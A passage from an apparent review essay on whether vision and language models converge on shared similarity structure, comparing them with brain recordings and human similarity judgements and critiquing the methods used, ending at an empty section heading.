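None of these groups disputes that separately trained vision and language models agree more than chance about which items belong together, at least when each item's neighbours are the closest 1% or so of the collection. They also accept that the agreement is partial. In Herbst and colleagues' tests with informative captions, neighbour overlap was just above 0.3 between vision and language models and about 0.5 between models of the same type. The lower figure is still substantial, since it slightly exceeds the overlap between CLIP's image and text encoders, which were trained on matching pairs.

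No study has found that vision and language models share exact distances, and none treats an uncorrected CKA score as enough to show convergence. The research groups still disagree about whether global agreement between models grows with capability and how much the models' fine-scale differences should count against the original hypothesis.

Broad agreement is useful but limited for people who hope to share concepts with AI. It could mean that a model places "honest" near "truthful" and far from "purple". To rely on the model's concept of honesty, people also need to know how it separates near neighbours, such as whether it groups a tactful omission with honest statements or with lies.

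## Comparisons with brains

Brains offer a partly independent check on whether different learners arrive at the same similarity structure. People designed every model in the 2026 re-tests and made most of their training data, whereas brains were not engineered and do not learn to see from captioned photographs. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) note that Huh and colleagues mention brains only in passing, and turn the remark into a prediction that if capable models and brains both represent the same reality, models should match brains more closely as they improve.

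### How researchers compare a model with a brain

Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of recording. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. It shows where activity occurs but responds slowly. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head and is much better than fMRI at showing when activity occurs. In monkeys, researchers can implant electrodes that record single neurons or small groups. With each method, researchers present the same images or text to the subject and the model, and get two lists of numbers for each item, one from the brain and one from the model.

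RSA correlates the pairwise dissimilarities in the two systems, so nobody has to work out which neuron corresponds to which unit in the network. Regression is more common. Researchers predict the response of each voxel or neuron from the model's features *x*₁ to *xₙ*:

predicted response = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*.

Researchers choose the weights *w* that minimize the squared error on one set of images, usually with a penalty on large weights. They then use these weights to predict the responses to images left out of the fitting. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses.

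The two methods can give very different results. On the earlier animal map, the whale was at (9, 9), the tuna at (9, 1) and the cow at (1, 9), where the second number is warm-bloodedness. Suppose a voxel responds only to warm-bloodedness, with a strength of 9 for the whale and the cow and 1 for the tuna. Regression can predict these responses perfectly by giving the first number a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1. But the RSA score is only 0.5, because the voxel responds identically to the whale and the cow, while the model puts the whale as far from the cow as from the tuna. Regression fits the weight of each feature to the brain data, so, like model stitching, it tests for shared information more than for shared similarity.

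Recordings are also noisy. A person's response to a picture varies from one viewing to the next, and no model can predict that variation. The noise ceiling is the score a perfect model would get. To estimate it, researchers can show each image many times, split the repetitions in half and correlate the average responses in the two halves. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) did this for 103 neurons. If the halves correlate at *r*, the reliability of all the repetitions combined is 2*r*/(1 + *r*). When *r* is 0.6, the reliability is 0.75, and a perfect model should correlate with the measurements at √0.75, or 0.87. A model that scores 0.52 has reached 60% of the ceiling.

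Some researchers use the agreement between people as the ceiling instead. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) explains why this can mislead. Suppose two people have the same similarity structure, but noise limits each recording's correlation with it to 0.6. The two recordings will correlate at only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A perfect model has no measurement noise, so it will correlate with each recording at 0.6 and seem to exceed the ceiling. In some brain regions with noisy signals, models did match a person's brain better than other people's brains did.

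### From monkey recordings to Brain-Score

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008 as a way to connect the branches of systems neuroscience. It can compare brain activity from a person in a scanner with activity from a monkey that has implanted electrodes. Studies have found similarities between human and monkey visual cortex, but Chen and Bonner (2025) say in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* that we still know little about which features mammals share and which belong to one species.

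Regression became popular after Daniel Yamins and colleagues used it to study the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which handles a late stage of object recognition in the primate brain. According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), a network trained only to name objects predicted the activity of IT neurons better than a network trained to predict that activity. This result raised the hope that engineers would explain the visual system as a by-product of building better AI.

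Brain-Score, an online leaderboard that began in 2018, lets anyone submit a model for testing on such recordings. In its main test of IT cortex, a regression learns from 90% of 2,560 images and predicts the responses recorded at 168 electrodes to the rest. Brain-Score then divides the result by the highest score the noise in the recordings allows.

### What vision models share with people

Much of the recent work uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, fMRI recordings of eight people who each looked at up to 10,000 photographs. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) combined it with MEG recordings of four people who saw 22,500 images. They trained versions of the vision model DINOv3 that differed in size, amount of training or type of image. DINOv3 learns without labels, so its training data didn't specify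 which objects belong together.

The regression score averaged 0.03 across voxels before training and 0.09 after. The best voxel reached 0.45, and these scores are not corrected for noise. Going from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the average only from 0.096 to 0.107, though the gain was larger in frontal regions than in early visual cortex. The models came to match early visual regions first and frontal regions last, and the regions they matched last were also those that grow most between infancy and adulthood.

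Raugel and colleagues also trained three copies of one model on 10 million images each: ordinary photographs, satellite images, or microscope images of cells. All three came to resemble the brain more during training. This is some of the better evidence that agreement does not require identical experience, since people do not grow up seeing microscope images of cells. The copy trained on ordinary photographs did best, even in the earliest visual region, which shows that experience also matters. However, the people in the scanner were looking at ordinary scenes, which gave that copy an advantage in the test.

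Chen and Bonner looked for features that many networks share. They split the representations of dozens of vision networks into more than 200,000 separate dimensions, then measured how well other networks could predict each one and how well the brain activity of the eight people could. Most dimensions were peculiar to one network, and brain activity predicted them poorly. Brain activity best predicted the few dimensions that nearly all the networks shared. The correlation between the two measures was 0.65 among networks with different designs and 0.68 among networks trained on different tasks. Shared dimensions tend to account for more of a network's variation, and controlling for this lowered the correlations to 0.40 and 0.32.

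Untrained networks also shared dimensions, because photographs have regularities that show up even in random filters, but brain activity predicted those dimensions much less well. The shared dimensions of trained networks grouped images by meaning, into categories such as people, sports, animals and food. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) also found that the dimensions vision models shared were more related to concepts than unshared ones, and that they predicted activity in macaque IT cortex well.

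Chen and Bonner warn that a dimension shared by many networks doesn't necessarily reflect something true. For example, networks all trained to count red pixels would perfectly share a dimension that has little in common with the brain. The main networks in their study also learned from similar pictures. But in a preliminary check, networks trained on faces, places, objects or busy scenes still shared some dimensions, and these were again the most brain-like.

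Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla asked whether models agree with people in the same parts of the brain where people agree with one another. They divided the cortex into 180 regions per hemisphere and used RSA to compare the eight people with each other and with 37 models. For vision models, the two kinds of agreement were very strongly correlated across regions (*R*² = 0.94). *R*² was 0.71 in a second dataset with four people and 0.80 in a third with three.

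Part of this relationship must come from noise, because both kinds of agreement are low wherever the scanner picks up a weak signal. But noise can't explain the results for language models, which received captions of the same photographs. They matched a region on the side of the brain that responds to bodies and movement, but their agreement with early visual cortex was near zero or negative. Removing the distinction between scenes with people or animals and scenes without them cut the agreement between people by 30% in the side region, compared with 8% in early visual cortex.

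Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, also found that living things stand out. Kamitani tested whether a change between two images, such as from an inanimate object to an animal, has corresponding effects in a brain and a network. On a scale where 0 means perfect correspondence and 1 means chance, the change from inanimate to animate scored 0.39 across five people and three networks, and the next best type of change scored 0.52. This suggests that people and networks agree about some kinds of difference much more than others, though the result depends on a third model, which Kamitani used to define the changes.

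### Matching one brain with another

Agreement between people gives some idea of how closely a model could match a person's brain activity. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, applied mini-vec2vec, the method that matches text encoders without known pairs, to the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. They first trained a separate encoder on each person's scans to give similar outputs whenever that person saw the same picture again. They then looked for rotations that lined up one person's outputs with another's, without using any pictures that both had seen.

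The test of the rotations used 515 pictures that everyone had seen. Given one person's response to a picture, the method identified another person's response to the same picture 82% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. Rotations preserve distances, so this is good evidence that people's visual similarity structures have a lot in common. But all eight encoders had the same design and training objective, which may have made their outputs more alike than the brains themselves are.

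The best of four AI models scored 51% on the same pictures, even though Marcos-Manchón and colleagues had used known pairs to fit it to each brain. They fitted the models in two ways, by regression and by a mapping close to a rotation. The table gives the correct picture's average rank among the 515 candidates, where 1 is perfect and 258 is chance.

| Model | Near-rotation | Regression |
|---|---|---|
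| ViT AugReg (vision) | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| CLIP (vision, trained with captions) | 21.7 | 7.9 |
| DINOv2 (vision) | 22.7 | 5.9 |
| MiniLM (language) | 35.6 | 27.1 |

The three vision models rank in the reverse order when compared by similarity structure instead of regression. DINOv2 contains the most information about the brain's responses, but ViT AugReg arranges images more like the brain does. Regression would therefore give the wrong answer about which model shares our similarity structure.

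### Language models and brain activity

Of the 25 fMRI studies of language models that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed, 22 used regression. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better, with each doubling in size improving prediction by about the same amount. The reviewers conclude that the evidence supports the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but some of the studies they describe give reasons to doubt it.

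Larger models also have more features, and the more features a regression can draw on, the more likely it is that some combination of them will track the brain's response, whatever the model has learned. Lin and colleagues corrected for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width. The larger models' advantage in predicting brain responses then shrank or even reversed. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) had reported a milder result for vision models on Brain-Score, where the number of features had no significant relationship with scores for IT cortex and a moderate one (0.46) with scores for V4, an earlier visual area.

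The way researchers divide their data can inflate scores too. Brain activity drifts slowly, so a scan taken during one sentence resembles the scan taken during the next. If the first sentence is in the fitting set and the second is in the test set, a regression can score well just because the two scans were taken close together. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) found that this strongly affected results on one widely used dataset. There, sentence length and position explained the score of an untrained GPT-2 XL, and features that ignore context largely explained the score of the trained model. On a second dataset, word position accounted for most of the trained model's score, and on a third the model did no better than chance. According to *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), Hadidi and colleagues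 have since confirmed that such choices can strongly affect the scores.

More recent models do not clearly continue the trend of larger models matching the brain better. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) compared three families of language models with brain data from nine people. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters did worse than larger ones, but those with 3 billion did as well as those with 7 to 14 billion. The amount of training text may also matter less than expected. In a study by Hosseini and colleagues, which López-Cardona and colleagues review, models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child to encounter while growing up, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions.

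Intervening on a model gives stronger evidence than comparing scores. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes versions of GPT-2 that became worse at language after being trained to match brain activity less well. Training a model to match the brain more closely made it better at language. So at least some of what the model shares with the brain is useful for handling language. This would be expected if the task itself leads learners toward certain representations, but the task here was processing sentences that people wrote for other people.

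### Do better models match the brain better?

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain activity. Models that performed better generally matched the brain better, though with diminishing returns. The correlation was strong for language models and moderate for vision models.

Linsley and colleagues found that the trend reverses among the most accurate vision models. On Brain-Score, models with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at predicting monkey IT cortex, up to about 70% accuracy, where they explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Above that level, more accurate models predicted the responses less well. A second set of recordings came from monkeys looking at different parts of natural images. On these, EVA-02, a 2023 model that names objects more accurately than people do, predicted IT cortex no better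 than a small model from 2019.

The two results are compatible, since an overall trend can hide a reversal among the best models. The accurate models also differ from the older ones in many ways besides accuracy. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, controlled for this by training more than 600 models themselves. Their scores levelled off instead of falling. If *C* is the amount of computing used in training, in suitable units, the curve for the match to the brain was

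score = 0.48 − 0.55 × *C*^(−0.16).

Each tenfold increase in computing closes about 31% of the remaining gap to 0.48, which is the curve's upper limit. The curve for the match to primates' mistakes in recognising objects rises more slowly, closing 13% of the remaining gap with each tenfold increase, but its limit is a perfect score of 1. A model could therefore confuse the same objects as a primate while representing them quite differently. Gokce and Schrimpf also found that the type of training data mattered, since training on handwritten digits barely improved the match.

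Linsley and colleagues think the most accurate models have found ways to recognise objects that primates don't use. They asked people to mark the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object, and found that the most accurate networks increasingly relied on other things, such as background textures. Training networks to use the parts that people marked made them better at predicting IT cortex. If this explanation is right, some of the earlier convergence occurred because moderately good solutions happened to resemble ours. That would count against the idea that greater capability leads to one shared structure, at least for the narrow task of naming objects in photographs. A system that also had to pick things up or avoid bumping into them might have less use for background textures.

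### Scores that hide differences

Two models can get the same score for similarity to a brain even when they share very different properties with it. Kamitani demonstrated this with an artificial world in which every object has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a size, an orientation and a colour. The simulated brain represented all five properties. One simulated model represented only the two positions, and another represented only the other three properties. A standard measure based on correlation gave both models a score of 0.99 for similarity to the brain, although the models had no properties in common. As in the ugly duckling theorem, the result depended on which properties the measure counted.

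*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) tested a real network, the model at the top of Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, by altering its internal features while holding its outputs fixed. The model's score for IT cortex could be anywhere from 0.618 to 0.719. On images and recording sites not used in the alteration, the score still varied by 0.039. A model's image classifications therefore don't determine how brain-like its features are, just as perfect reconstruction did not determine how far a linear autoencoder stretched its coordinates.

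Models with equal scores can also differ from one another. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) took models that matched one brain region equally well and checked how well they matched all the other regions. If a model really resembled that region, its pattern of scores across the brain should look like that of the same region in another person. No model's pattern matched as closely as people's patterns matched each other, and the models with the highest individual scores often didn't have the most brain-like patterns. Gröger and colleagues cite further evidence that the choice of measure can completely change which models seem closest to the brain.

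RSA scores can also reflect just a few broad distinctions, much as CKA scores did in Koepke and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its five or ten most widely shared dimensions, its RSA score with visual cortex hardly fell and often rose slightly. Yet Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, found that the variation in people's brain responses to natural scenes is spread over thousands of dimensions, each contributing a little less than the one before. A network could therefore score well on RSA by matching people on the ten broadest dimensions, even if it differed on nearly all the rest.

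### What agreement among brains can show

People's brains resemble one another in how they group things more than models resemble them, but this is little evidence of similarity that exists independently of minds. People share ancestors, senses and much of their surroundings, any of which could explain the resemblance. Monkeys are a somewhat better comparison because they don't have human language, so it can't explain why their visual cortex resembles ours. But they are also primates, with eyes and visual areas like ours, and humans and monkeys could have inherited the same way of grouping things from a common ancestor.

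Common descent can't explain agreement between a network's representations and a monkey's, but imitation by engineers might. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) point out that common network designs borrow features of the visual system, such as processing in successive stages. Like Ramidi and Scharp, they also note that people supply the data. Bosch and colleagues argue that an animal's or a network's *Umwelt*, the part of the world it can sense and act on, determines its representations. On this view, today's networks match human brains because people have given them a human *Umwelt*.

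Their main evidence is that differences between species are systematic. Bees see ultraviolet light but not red, and find flowers by markings that people cannot see. Mantis shrimps have 16 types of light receptor, while people have three. Bats and dolphins locate things by echo, and migrating birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. They say each of these differences suits the animal's way of life, whereas the differences should look like random error if every learner were converging on one best representation.

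These examples are better evidence of what animals can detect than of how they group what they detect. Two animals with different senses could still sort the same objects into the same kinds, as people with and without sight do. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be common to all animals. Sight, touch, whiskers and echoes carry very different information, but each can reveal a solid object in an animal's path. Light receptors have evolved independently several times, which is evidence that similar problems can lead to similar solutions without common descent.

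The hypothesis makes a prediction that separates it from stronger forms of convergence. Bosch and colleagues expect that a bee with a larger brain and more experience would still not see the world as people do, because its body and goals would be different. Wentworth would expect today's bees to see the world differently from us, since evolution selected them for a few particular tasks. They disagree about what would happen to a bee under pressure to become good at almost everything, which can't be tested on any existing animal.

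Experiments could still narrow down the explanations for these matches. Bosch and colleagues suggest studying smell and echolocation, and finding out which networks group with people and which with mice. Bats would be good subjects because they can learn the shapes of objects from echoes alone, though as mammals they share some ancestry with us. If a bat's brain arranged a set of objects by echo much as ours does by sight, shared senses could not explain the match. If a network trained only on echoes did the same, shared ancestry could not explain it either, though people would still have chosen the objects.

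## Comparisons with human similarity judgements

Researchers can also ask people and a model the same questions about which things are alike. To judge how well the answers match, they need to know how much people agree with one another and whether one person's answers stay the same when the question changes.

### How people's judgements shift

In the 1970s, the psychologist Amos Tversky found that people rated North Korea as more similar to "Red China" than Red China was to North Korea. No map that represents similarity as distance between points can reproduce this, because distance is the same in both directions. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) describes Tversky's explanation that people who compare A with B give extra weight to the features that only A has. China was the more prominent country, so starting the comparison from China brought in more differences.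 Order can even change the point of a comparison, since saying that surgeons are like butchers criticises surgeons, while saying that butchers are like surgeons compliments butchers.

How similar people judge two items to be also depends on the other items they are shown. Tversky asked some people which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, and 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland in the list, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky proposed that people tended to group the countries by political system when the list included Poland, since Poland and Hungary were both communist, and by geography when it included Norway.

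Some of this swing could come from Norway taking votes from Sweden. But if everyone had a fixed ranking of countries by their similarity to Austria, nobody who chose Sweden from the first list would choose Hungary from the second, so Hungary could get at most the 51% who had not chosen Sweden. It got 60%, so the new list seems to have changed some people's rankings, though by less than the raw percentages suggest.

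Medin and colleagues showed that a comparison can also change which features people see. They gave 24 students pairs of drawings and asked for similarities and differences. One drawing had three or four prongs, depending on whether a bump at the end counted as a prong. Students tended to see three prongs when the other drawing clearly had three, and four when it clearly had four. Across 17 ambiguous drawings, an average of 15.75 descriptions fitted the drawing it was paired with and 4.86 fitted the alternative. For four unambiguous drawings, the pattern reversed (6.25 against 19.25), because students mostly mentioned how the two drawings differed.

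Medin and colleagues argue that such shifts are systematic. Tversky could predict the change in the Austria experiment from how a separate group had sorted the same countries. The order of a comparison, the alternatives and the ambiguity of a drawing each have a predictable effect, so a theory that includes them can account for the variation. The process of comparison also constrains similarity judgements. If one person wears a striped shirt and another wears striped trousers, it is unclear whether they share the property "striped". People settle such questions by first matching up the parts of the two things.

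This also answers Goodman's complaint that "similar" becomes redundant once we say in what respect. People usually call things similar because they share several properties, and expect them to share more. For example, someone who meets an unfamiliar snake that resembles a rattlesnake has reason to keep away even without knowing what else the two have in common. If Medin and colleagues are right, people share a way of producing similarity structures to suit the context more than they share a single structure, so a model could match their judgements in one context but not in another.

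### Differences between people

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured how much individuals differ. They asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half the participants judged animals and half judged politicians. Each person answered the same 36 questions twice, all about one animal or politician. The two answers matched in 88% of cases.

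Marti and colleagues then looked for the simplest division of people into groups that explained the answers, assuming that two members of a group agree as often as one person does with their own earlier answer. Among about 100 people, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. Participants also overestimated how many others would agree with them.

Marti and colleagues report that two people picked at random agreed 50% of the time on average, with a range of 33% to 62% across concepts. These figures are hard to interpret, because on a question with two possible answers, random pairs from a large group agree at least half the time however divided the group is. If 70% of people choose the penguin, for example, a random pair agrees with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The measure therefore must not be a simple rate of agreement. The analysis of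 groups does not depend on this measure, but it does not show how far apart the groups are, since two people with different versions of "finch" could still agree on most comparisons.

Similarity judgements may also vary between speakers of different languages. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) quotes the linguist William Croft's view that the categories built into grammar differ between languages but map onto a common conceptual space. If Croft is right, speakers of different languages could still share a similarity structure. The main comparisons of people with AI can't test this, because nearly all of their human judgements come from English speakers.

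### From choices to dimensions

Many of these comparisons use the odd-one-out task. A participant sees three objects, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car (the example in *VICE*, 2022), and decides which two are most alike. The third object provides context for the choice. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. The similarity of two objects is how often people pair them across many such triplets.

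The THINGS project collected these choices for photographs of 1,854 objects, from "aardvark" to "zucchini". The objects form about 1.06 billion triplets, far too many to test, so the project gathered 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people. To find the properties behind the choices, researchers use a procedure along these lines:

1. Give every object a list of numbers, none of them below zero, with one number for each dimension. The starting values are random.
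2. Calculate the similarity *s* of each pair in a triplet as the dot product of the two lists.
3. Turn the three similarities into probabilities. The chance that people choose a pair is *e*^*s* for that pair divided by the sum of *e*^*s* for all three pairs.
4. Adjust the numbers to make the choices that people actually made more probable, with a penalty that pushes most numbers to zero, and drop any dimension that hardly any object uses.

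Suppose there are two dimensions, one for animals and one for vehicles. A picture of a dog has the values (2, 0), a canoe (0, 2), and a horse pulling a cart (1, 1). The cart picture has a similarity of 2 with each of the others, while the dog and the canoe have a similarity of 0. The procedure therefore predicts that 47% of people will pair the cart with the dog, 47% will pair it with the canoe, and 6% will pair the dog with the canoe.

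The procedure uses no information about what the dimensions should mean, but people can easily label most of the 66 it finds in the THINGS choices, with labels such as "food-related", "red" or "tubular". In effect, it recovers the privileged features from the choices. Rotated versions of the dimensions would fit the choices equally well, but the procedure favours lists with many zeros and no negative numbers, which leads it to a version people find easy to read.

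Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* that the 66 dimensions predict 64.1% of new human choices, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The highest achievable score is about 67%, because people shown the same three objects often disagree. This is strong evidence of a common structure behind people's choices about everyday objects. But that structure is an average over thousands of people, and the odd-one-out task doesn't distinguish how similar A is to B from how similar B is to A, so it can't detect an asymmetry like the one between North Korea and China.

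### What vision networks weight

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) gave the same task to VGG-16, a 2014 vision network that names the object in a photograph. For each triplet, they took the representations from the network's second-to-last layer and counted the pair with the largest dot product as the network's choice. They did this for 20 million triplets of photographs of the THINGS objects, then used the same method to extract dimensions from the network's choices and from people's.

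The network and people had similar numbers of dimensions, 70 and 68, but the similarities they gave to pairs of objects correlated at only 0.55. Some matched dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, and others much less. Raters who didn't know which dimensions came from the network judged that most human dimensions concerned meaning, while many of the network's concerned appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, although it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from captions.

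Even dimensions that looked alike could differ. The network's "animal" dimension was low for some pictures of animals and high for cages and mesh. Mahner and colleagues also found many triplets where people and the network made the same choice for different reasons. Matching choices are weak evidence of matching concepts when the features that people and the network rely on usually occur together. A network that relied partly on cages would sort pictures from a zoo much as people do, but might misjudge pictures of empty cages.

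The comparison is not entirely even, because only the people were asked about similarity. Mahner and colleagues point out that people, too, may rely on appearance when they only have to recognise an object.

In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that a vision model's size and design had essentially no effect on how well it matched human judgements, whereas its training images and objective had a much larger effect. This fits the idea that agreement comes from shared conditions better than the idea that more powerful learners arrive at our groupings by themselves.

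### Training models to judge as people do

Developers can also train models to match human judgements more closely. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear map to a large vision model's representations so that the transformed representations predicted both people's choices in THINGS and how much people disagreed. They used this "teacher" to label a vast number of new triplets of ImageNet images, usually two from one broad cluster and one from another. They then trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's similarities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

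To test the results, they collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people at three levels. Coarse triplets contain objects from three quite different categories, fine triplets contain objects from one category, and boundary triplets test whether people notice where one category ends and another begins. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which a person or a model chose the same object as the majority.

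| Triplets | One person against the majority of the others | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 62 | 36–57 | 66–69 |
| Fine | 66 | 46–63 | 59–63 |
| Boundary | 89 | 70–94 | up to 93 |

Many ordinary vision models handled boundaries well but did badly on coarse triplets. One model placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and moved them towards other animals only after the extra training. Re-tests of convergence between models found agreement about broad categories, but that is closer to the boundary test, because models can group two dogs together without agreeing on whether a dog is more like a fish or a tree.

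On coarse triplets, the trained models agreed with the majority more often than a typical person did, but they still disagreed with it about a third of the time. On fine triplets, they did no better than a typical person. As with brain recordings, a model can score higher than the level of agreement between people, and one that always predicted the majority's choice would score 100%.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which learned from language as well as pictures, but this did not close the gap. They did about as well as the better vision models before the extra training, or slightly better, and substantially worse than the vision models after it.

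The extra training also improved the models' accuracy in 32 of 40 tests that required classifying images from one example per category. Human groupings are evidently useful, though the tests mostly used categories that people had chosen, such as pet breeds and flower species. Vision models that had originally arranged images quite differently became much more alike after the training, which shows directly that a shared teacher can produce agreement.

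### Adding context

The trained models still give each image one fixed position, whereas people's judgements depend on context. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) let the context change how much each feature counts. They used data from an experiment in which people saw an image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. They turned each answer into triplets made up of the two chosen images and one that the person had not chosen. Their model weights features according to the central image when it compares the three images in a triplet.

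In one of their examples, the three images show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, and the central image shows a deer. A model without context pairs the two vehicles, so it leaves out the dog. People and the model with context both leave out the canoe. In the earlier two-dimensional example, we could represent the deer's influence by multiplying the animal dimension by 1.5 and the vehicle dimension by 0.5. The cart's similarity to the dog then rises to 3 and to the canoe falls to 1, so the predicted share of people who leave out the canoe rises from 47% to 84%.

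Context improved accuracy by up to 15% over a model without it, and it still helped models that had already learned from human judgements in Muttenthaler and colleagues' study. This supports the view that shifts in people's judgements follow rules that a system can learn. But the size of the gain partly reflects how Born and colleagues built the triplets. Participants chose images that resembled the central one rather than picking an odd one out, so a model that ignores the central image lacks the basis for their judgements. The model also learned its rule from human choices, so it is unclear whether a system would develop the same rule without them.

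### What language models share with people

Du and colleagues gave the THINGS triplets to two models that are now several generations old, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Gemini received pictures of the objects, while GPT-3.5 received their names and short definitions. The researchers extracted 66 dimensions from each model's choices, which numbered about 4.7 million per model. 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human dimension at more than 0.4.

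Animals, food and technology were important for GPT-3.5, Gemini and people. Both models lacked human dimensions for colours such as red and black, but they sometimes drew finer distinctions than people, as GPT-3.5 did between wild animals and livestock. When Du and colleagues used the dimensions to sort objects into 18 categories, accuracy was 83% with GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78% with Gemini's and 87% with people's.

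These results are weak evidence for convergence, because GPT-3.5 had learned from human writing about the objects it compared and was also given a human definition of each one. The missing colours are more informative. Definitions seldom mention the colour of the particular object in a photograph, and a language model's choices were closer to people's when it was given descriptions of the photographs themselves. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a similar limit in a comparison of about 4,442 words. Models that had learned only from text matched people on features unrelated to the senses and movement, but not on sensory and movement-related features. Huh and colleagues' weaker version of convergence would predict this pattern.

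The similarities a model reports can also differ from those in its internal representations. Du and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL, an open model that takes text and images, on 48 objects. Similarities based on its choices correlated with people's at 0.70, while similarities taken directly from its representations correlated at 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which takes only text, the two figures were close (0.51 and 0.49). Asking a model which things are alike may therefore overstate how closely its internal similarities match people's.

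Measured similarity also depends on how the question is asked. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared similarities from three tasks: listing features, judging triplets and rating pairs. People's answers were consistent across the tasks, despite the shifts that Tversky found, but an early language model's were not. Its triplet judgements accounted for 80% of the variation in people's triplet judgements, but its ratings of pairs accounted for only 14%.

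Later work has looked for what makes language models more human-like. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. Each model made 35,000 judgements about which of two objects was more similar to a third. Models with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, matched people significantly better than those without it, and the number of parameters had limited influence.

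Instruction tuning may make a model's concepts more human, or it may just make the model better at answering the question. If the latter, the concepts of models without instruction tuning are closer to ours than their scores suggest. Studdiford and colleagues note that no standard benchmark fully accounted for the differences between models, so a model's general ability is not a reliable guide to how closely its similarity judgements match those of humans.

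### Compression and detail

Shani and colleagues compared the representations of more than 40 language models, rather than the models' answers, with results from classic psychology experiments. In these experiments, Eleanor Rosch and other psychologists asked people how good an example of its category each item was. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

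The researchers grouped the items by the models' representations and compared the groups with people's categories, using a score where 0 means chance and 1 means identical groupings. The score averaged about 0.55 across models when taken from each model's best layer. Larger models did not always score higher. BERT-large, an early language model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as well as or better than models a hundred times larger.

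The models roughly reproduced human category boundaries but did much worse on typicality, which is how central a member is to its category. Shani and colleagues measured how close the representations of words such as "robin" and "penguin" were to that of "bird", and compared the results with people's typicality ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2, although BERT reached 0.38.

To explain the difference, they proposed that models and people strike different balances between compression and detail. They score a set of groups by

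cost = bits + *β* × spread,

where a lower cost is better. The bits measure how much the groups reveal about which item is which. Dividing eight birds into two equal groups gives 1 bit, and dividing them into four pairs gives 2 bits. The spread is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its group, and *β*, which was 1 in their main comparison, sets how much the spread counts. Smaller groups use more bits but usually have less spread.

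The models' groups had a lower cost than people's categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour compression, while people keep detail that helps them reason flexibly. However, the comparison is biased towards the models. It measures spread in the space of a model's own representations, and the models' groups come from k-means, a procedure that chooses groups to minimise that spread. People's categories would probably do worse on this test even if they were very efficient for the information people have.

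The typicality result has a similar weakness because it depends on distances between representations of single words. A model could represent a robin and a penguin at equal distances from "bird" and still answer correctly when asked which is more typical. The study could not include GPT-5 or Claude because their internal representations are not public.

### Newer models and harder concepts

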